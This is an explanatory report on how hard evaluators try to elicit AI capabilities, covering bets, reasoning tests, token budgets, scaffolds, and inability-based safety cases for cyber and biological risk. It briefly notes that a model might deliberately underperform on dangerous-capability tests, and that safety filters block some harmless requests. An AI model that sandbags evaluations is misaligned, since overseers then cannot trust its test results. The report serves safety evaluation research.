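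On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o passed all five on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The agreed number of attempts and the deadline worked well. The main arguments were about what counted as a correct picture, and an independent judge was the best protection against them.

The terms tested whether a model could ever produce the right picture, not whether it did so reliably. If each picture were an independent attempt, a model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have about a 77% chance of winning. DALL-E 2 had failed all five prompts when the bet began, so the bet could only detect improvement.

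In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed general mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He is right that the bet couldn't settle the question of general mastery. The bet would have been more informative if someone had written new prompts of the same kind on the final day.

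### A failure with control questions

Critics can also strengthen a reported failure by testing the obvious excuses for it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a short problem called Alice in Wonderland. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

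The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and asked each one at least 30 times per prompt. Some prompts only set the format of the answer, some also encouraged careful thought, and others told the model to write only the answer. With all three kinds of prompt, GPT-4 got one version right nearly every time and almost never got another right.

The control questions kept the description of the family and changed what the model had to work out. One asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original. Others asked how many siblings Alice had and how many brothers her sister had. Models that almost always failed the original did well on these. So a defender can't easily blame the failure on the numbers, the family words or the addition.

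The models in the study date from 2023 to 2025. In the main test, GPT-4o did best among the models without built-in reasoning, averaging 59%. Claude 3 Opus scored 51% and GPT-4 scored 48%, while most others scored well below 40%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the problem became public. It solved nearly all the original versions but did badly on an unpublished one that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. They trained a small Llama model on the original and saw the same pattern. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's scores, but it is far from certain because Claude came out so soon after the problem.

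Newer reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, though its score still depended heavily on the numbers in the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on three later versions, and their scores varied much less. The researchers couldn't rule out leakage for these two either.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.4 handled long lines of people well with reasoning on, so the best current models would probably solve the problem about Alice's family easily, though that prediction is based on a different task. The study's controls are more useful than its scores, because anyone can reuse them with a new model.

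### Objections to fixed terms

Any budget is arbitrary, but it only has to be clear, because the conclusion applies only to that budget. Testers can also report a curve of scores against tokens instead of choosing a single cut-off, as AISI did in its study of budgets.

A single set of long runs can produce a whole curve of score against token budget. METR (2026) did this when it compared scaffolds, counting every run that had not finished within a given number of tokens as a failure at that budget. This method may slightly underrate a model at small budgets, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens might work faster.

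Fixed terms can also favour one model over another. In Starace's study, the planner-then-executor scaffold gave Gemini the best Level 2 score of any combination, but gave Haiku its worst Level 1 score. METR found preliminary signs that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January, it found that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system. The difference between the systems was very small when METR repeated the comparison with three models on a larger set of tasks.

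It is best to fix the effort and let the prompts differ. Testers could give each model the same number of practice tasks and hours of work, then test it with the prompt and scaffold that did best on those tasks. This is fairer, though a tester who knows one company's models well may still get more out of them. Starace suggests trying at least one other scaffold, which takes less work and would show whether the result depends on the first.

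Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious difficulty in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Finding the best a model can do may take far too much effort to repeat over hundreds of tasks. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. Kapoor and colleagues recommend also running a few long, realistic tasks, in which people may help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing.

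An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. An automated test could easily have recorded a failure when the software crashed.

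This is good evidence that an agent can publish an app, but one success doesn't show how often it would do so. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the researchers could always have spent more or helped in another way. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want testers to record every intervention, report the cost and, where possible, report the success rate per dollar or over many attempts. Open-ended effort is a good way to look for a success, but a failure is informative only if testers state how much effort they made.

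Some abilities are also difficult to score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In a dispute about a task like this, the two sides would have to agree on the judges as well as the budget.

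### A protocol both sides could sign

Suppose a sceptic and a defender disagree about whether a model can plan. They decide to test it on block-stacking problems with invented names for the objects and actions, like the ones Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4. With 20 blocks, the defender expects the model to solve at least 80% of the problems, and the sceptic expects no more than 50%. If their predictions were the same, they would need to choose a different number of blocks or a different task.

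| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with reasoning at its highest setting and no tools |
| Preparation | The defender has three days and $500 to improve the prompt on 40 practice problems |
| Prompt | The defender submits one prompt for all the test problems, and the sceptic checks that it contains no method written for a particular problem |
| Test problems | A program then generates 100 new problems, using invented names that the sceptic chooses |
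| Attempts | One per problem, with up to 100,000 tokens |
| Reruns | Only after a crash or another spurious failure, as judged by a third person who doesn't know whether the plan was correct |
| Scoring | Software checks whether each plan works and ignores harmless differences in layout |
| Controls | The same 100 problems with ordinary names, and 50 questions about whether a single move is allowed under the invented names |
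| Publication | All prompts and transcripts, the total cost, and the scores at 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens |

If the model solves 75 or more of the renamed problems, the defender wins. If it solves 60 or fewer, the sceptic wins, and anything in between is a draw. A model with a true success rate of 80% on such problems would score at least 75 about 91% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would score 60 or less about 98% of the time. If the problems are independent, the wrong side would win less than once in 100,000 tests with either model.

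The controls help explain a low score. If the model gets fewer than 45 of the single-move questions right, it probably hasn't understood the invented rules, so the bet is off. If it understands the rules and solves the problems with ordinary names but not the renamed ones, the sceptic has good evidence that it was relying on familiar words.

They also agree on what they can say afterwards. If the defender loses, they can blame the prompt only after finding one that gets the model to solve at least 75 of another 100 new problems under the same limits. If the sceptic loses, they can call the success recall only after naming a change that shouldn't matter to a planner and showing that it lowers the score to 60 or less on another 100 new problems.

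## How much effort is enough before calling a model incapable of something dangerous?

A developer who says that a model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack is making a claim about every prompt, tool and scaffold an attacker might try, but the evidence is a limited number of tests that the model failed. If the claim is wrong, the developer could release a dangerous model without protections.

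How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose treating a dangerous model as harmless would be 100 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. The developer should then add safeguards unless the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 1%. In the earlier worked example, which started from 50%, getting below 1% would take 13 failures if a capable model would succeed 30% of the time, or 90 if it would succeed only 5% of the time. If all the tests might share a hidden flaw, more tests of the same kind may never bring the probability below 1%.

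### The 2024 template for an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous ability even without safeguards.

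The argument moves from a broad claim to specific test results, and each step can fail:

| Step | Claim in the example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Familiar attacks pose no unacceptable risk, and monitoring will catch new ones | A new attack does its harm before anyone can respond |
| Attacker | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | The developer doesn't know about an attack method that governments keep secret |
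| Tasks | Certain hacking exercises are a good proxy for this ability | Evaluators choose exercises that the model does badly on |
| Test | The model scored below the apprentice's level | Evaluators did too little to elicit the ability |

The last row concerns elicitation. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. For sophisticated attackers, they want the best available methods, including a thorough search for prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolds, and further training on the task. Evaluators should keep improving these on a development set until they see no more spurious failures and extra work brings little gain, much as METR's guidelines recommend. Ideally, they would stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement.

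Goemans and colleagues accept a written record of the work, with transcripts, for independent reviewers to check as evidence of adequate effort. A developer can also show that it followed outside guidelines, passed an audit of its procedures and kept up with the best published agents. If a model still fails after further training on good examples, that is useful evidence because the lack of a good prompt probably isn't the cause. But a government might have better examples, such as a private database of software flaws, and people who find better methods may keep them secret. Their template also covers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms, which would make its failures poor evidence of what it can do.

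Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds to allow for such gaps. If a score of 60% would be dangerous and better elicitation might add 15 points, the developer should stop claiming the model is incapable once it scores 45%. But those 15 points are hard to estimate because the gain from extra effort varies so much between benchmarks.

The template treats each claim as true or false, with probabilities suggested as a later addition. Adding them would make the uncertainty much clearer. If a safety case depends on six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%.

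The advice to concentrate on the easiest ways of causing harm is also weak. It assumes that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, but language models sometimes fail at easier tasks and succeed at harder ones. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that a near-final version of the o1-preview model solved none of the college-level hacking challenges but 2.5% of the professional ones. OpenAI explained that the professional set was larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions were shortcuts the organisers hadn't foreseen. Although shortcuts are poor evidence of understanding, an attacker can still use them to break into a system.

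### METR and o1-preview

METR tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, before its release in September 2024. METR received an earlier version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. On multi-step agent tasks, the model did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. Even so, OpenAI reported that METR "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do.

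One reason was that the model's reasoning and planning looked strong. Another was how much it improved with a little work on the scaffold. It did worse than the public models with a simple scaffold, but it caught up with Claude after METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among several options at each step. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small share seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR believed that more computing power or a little further training would raise the scores again.

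METR was right not to treat its scores as an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. If a few days of work removes many failures, a few more days will probably remove others. METR couldn't rule out in the time available that the model was dangerous, though this doesn't mean that it was. OpenAI's own safety group was more confident, and in the same document rated the risk from the model's autonomy as low.

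There were similar doubts about the full o1 model that December. The American and British government institutes that tested it, US AISI and UK AISI, wrote in *AISI pre-deployment evaluation OpenAI o1* (2024) that nobody should take their results as showing whether a system was safe to release. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought o1 had scored so unreasonably badly on many of OpenAI's danger tests that he wouldn't take them seriously as measures of its abilities.

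METR was more willing to set an upper limit on a model's abilities a year later. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, METR treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on what the model could do in the real world. It reasoned that agents had been improving fairly smoothly and rarely did as well in real situations as in benchmarks. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Experience with earlier models is a reasonable basis for such a limit, but it would be a poor guide if a new model improved on them suddenly.

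METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models, using test scores, real-world effects, and information requested from the companies. The conclusion would then depend less on how well someone prompted one model in one week.

### Inability claims in 2026

Inability arguments have become harder to make as models have improved. In 2024, OpenAI rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk as low. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra's as Critical, the highest level, and by then OpenAI had retired its old hacking challenges because they had become too easy. The 2024 rating could still have been correct for o1-preview, but OpenAI can no longer argue that its leading model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks, so it has to rely on safeguards.

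In biology, developers now argue that their models are incapable only at a higher level of danger than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic treats this model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, though it isn't certain that the model can. Anthropic claims inability only at the next level, CB-2, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

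Anthropic reports that most testers in its elicitation effort used an earlier version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and that they had web search and research tools. Experts tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the level of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, but two of the chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. This gap suggests that the result depended heavily on who was testing.

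The small number of testers also limits the conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. If nine experts chosen at random all failed to get world-class help, the share of such experts who could get it might still be as high as 28%, by the exact method behind the rule of three. The review agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but criticises Anthropic for not publishing any third-party check of that conclusion.

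"You prompted it wrong" is a weaker objection to this claim than it usually is, because a model that only a rare expert can prompt well doesn't replace that expert. Anthropic's own science fellows found that they needed specialist knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. In a debate about reasoning, a defender of the model could blame failures on the user's lack of that knowledge.

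General skill with language models is different, because a well-resourced team could hire someone who has it. Anthropic allowed for this by pairing each of five biologists with a language-model expert for a 16-hour exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists. This is some evidence against the claim that the model is incapable, though the specialists were slightly better at spotting technical problems.

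The automated tests alone don't support the claim either. In one, the model had eight attempts to analyse and design RNA sequences, each with up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. It beat the 75th percentile of human participants on both main measures. The outside reviewers suspected the test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours and two million tokens, but it gave the model eight earlier attempts to learn from, so we can't tell how much the larger budget helped.

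Anthropic's conclusion therefore rests mainly on weaknesses that people noticed, such as a lack of new ideas and overoptimistic plans. Anthropic reports that better prompts and scaffolds partly fixed these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". It acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers. Without the transcripts, the public can't check how persistent the effort was.

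OpenAI makes a similar claim about Astra, which it places below Critical in biology. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, so the claim also needs a reason to think that better elicitation wouldn't raise the scores to the danger level. On a test about viruses used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528, fairly close to the threshold of 0.600. The margins on the other three tests were larger, and OpenAI also ran those tests on a version without refusal training. It describes all four thresholds as preliminary.

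### What the EU Code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (version dated 10 July 2025) sets a standard for elicitation by developers of the most capable models. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of missing an ability, such as larger computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, further training and better prompts. Developers must at least match what relevant attackers could elicit, as well as the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have.

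Under another appendix, evaluators should get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. METR had about half that time with any version of o1-preview.

The Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could start enforcing against them on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2. The listed practices include flexible token limits in cyber tests and giving a model five attempts at a question.

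Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the companies' own safety frameworks, define levels of danger partly by who would use the model. Each definition implies a different amount of elicitation:

| Source | User or attacker | What this implies for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with basic technical training | Ordinary prompts and readily available tools |
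| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Skilled prompting, custom tools and long runs |
| OpenAI, High in biology | A novice | Ordinary prompts and readily available tools |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | An expert, or a model working without people | Expert prompting, or a strong scaffold and long unattended runs |
| EU Code | Whoever is relevant to the risk | At least the best available methods, and at least what the attacker could do |

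Except for the EU Code's entry, the last column is inferred from the definitions. The Code's standard is the strictest because it requires both kinds of effort. The best available methods go far beyond what a novice attacker could do, but even the best published methods may fall short of what a government with private data could do.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

If evaluators specify an attacker's skill, time and money, they can test whether that person is likely to get a dangerous result from the model, instead of trying to show that nobody could. They then have a reason to stop once they have tried clearly harder than that attacker could. Without a specified attacker, they stop when they run out of money or reach the release date.

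The EU Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a specific attacker, an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. The appendix on elicitation has no such figures, but developers could publish their own. Readers could then judge whether, say, three experts working for a week were a fair substitute for that attacker.

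The description should also cover what the attacker can check. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, so a cyber test should give the model that feedback. A biology test usually shouldn't, because someone planning a biological weapon can't easily check the model's advice without laboratory work.

Matching the effort of one attacker isn't enough if there are many. If 100 people try independently, each with a 1% chance of finding a method that works, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person may publish the method. A novice can then use a prompt or scaffold that only an expert could have written. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test with the best available methods even when the expected attacker is a novice, and to test again when better methods appear.

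### Could any model pass?

If evaluators never stop trying, they may make every model look dangerous. They could train a weak model to recite a working attack, or put the attack in the prompt and ask the model to copy it. If such results counted, no developer could clear a model, and the tests wouldn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

To decide how much effort is enough, evaluators should compare what an attacker can do with and without the model. Goemans and colleagues do this by asking whether a model raises a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. An attacker who already has a working attack gains nothing when a model repeats it. The best test would give similar people the same task and let only some of them use the model. Such experiments are expensive, though, and volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers.

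A more serious version of the concern is that several cautious assumptions, each sensible alone, could together lead evaluators to judge a harmless model dangerous. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in some biology tests, because a model that refuses may know the answer. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. On another, about correcting laboratory procedures, it raised the score only from 41% to 45%, still below the 54% threshold. So counting refusals as correct doesn't push every score past its threshold, and a score that stays below the threshold even then is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

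A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can still release it with safeguards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 and added extra biology safeguards even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. Safeguards also deny users some legitimate help, and Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters block some harmless requests. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download needs much stronger evidence of inability before release, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.
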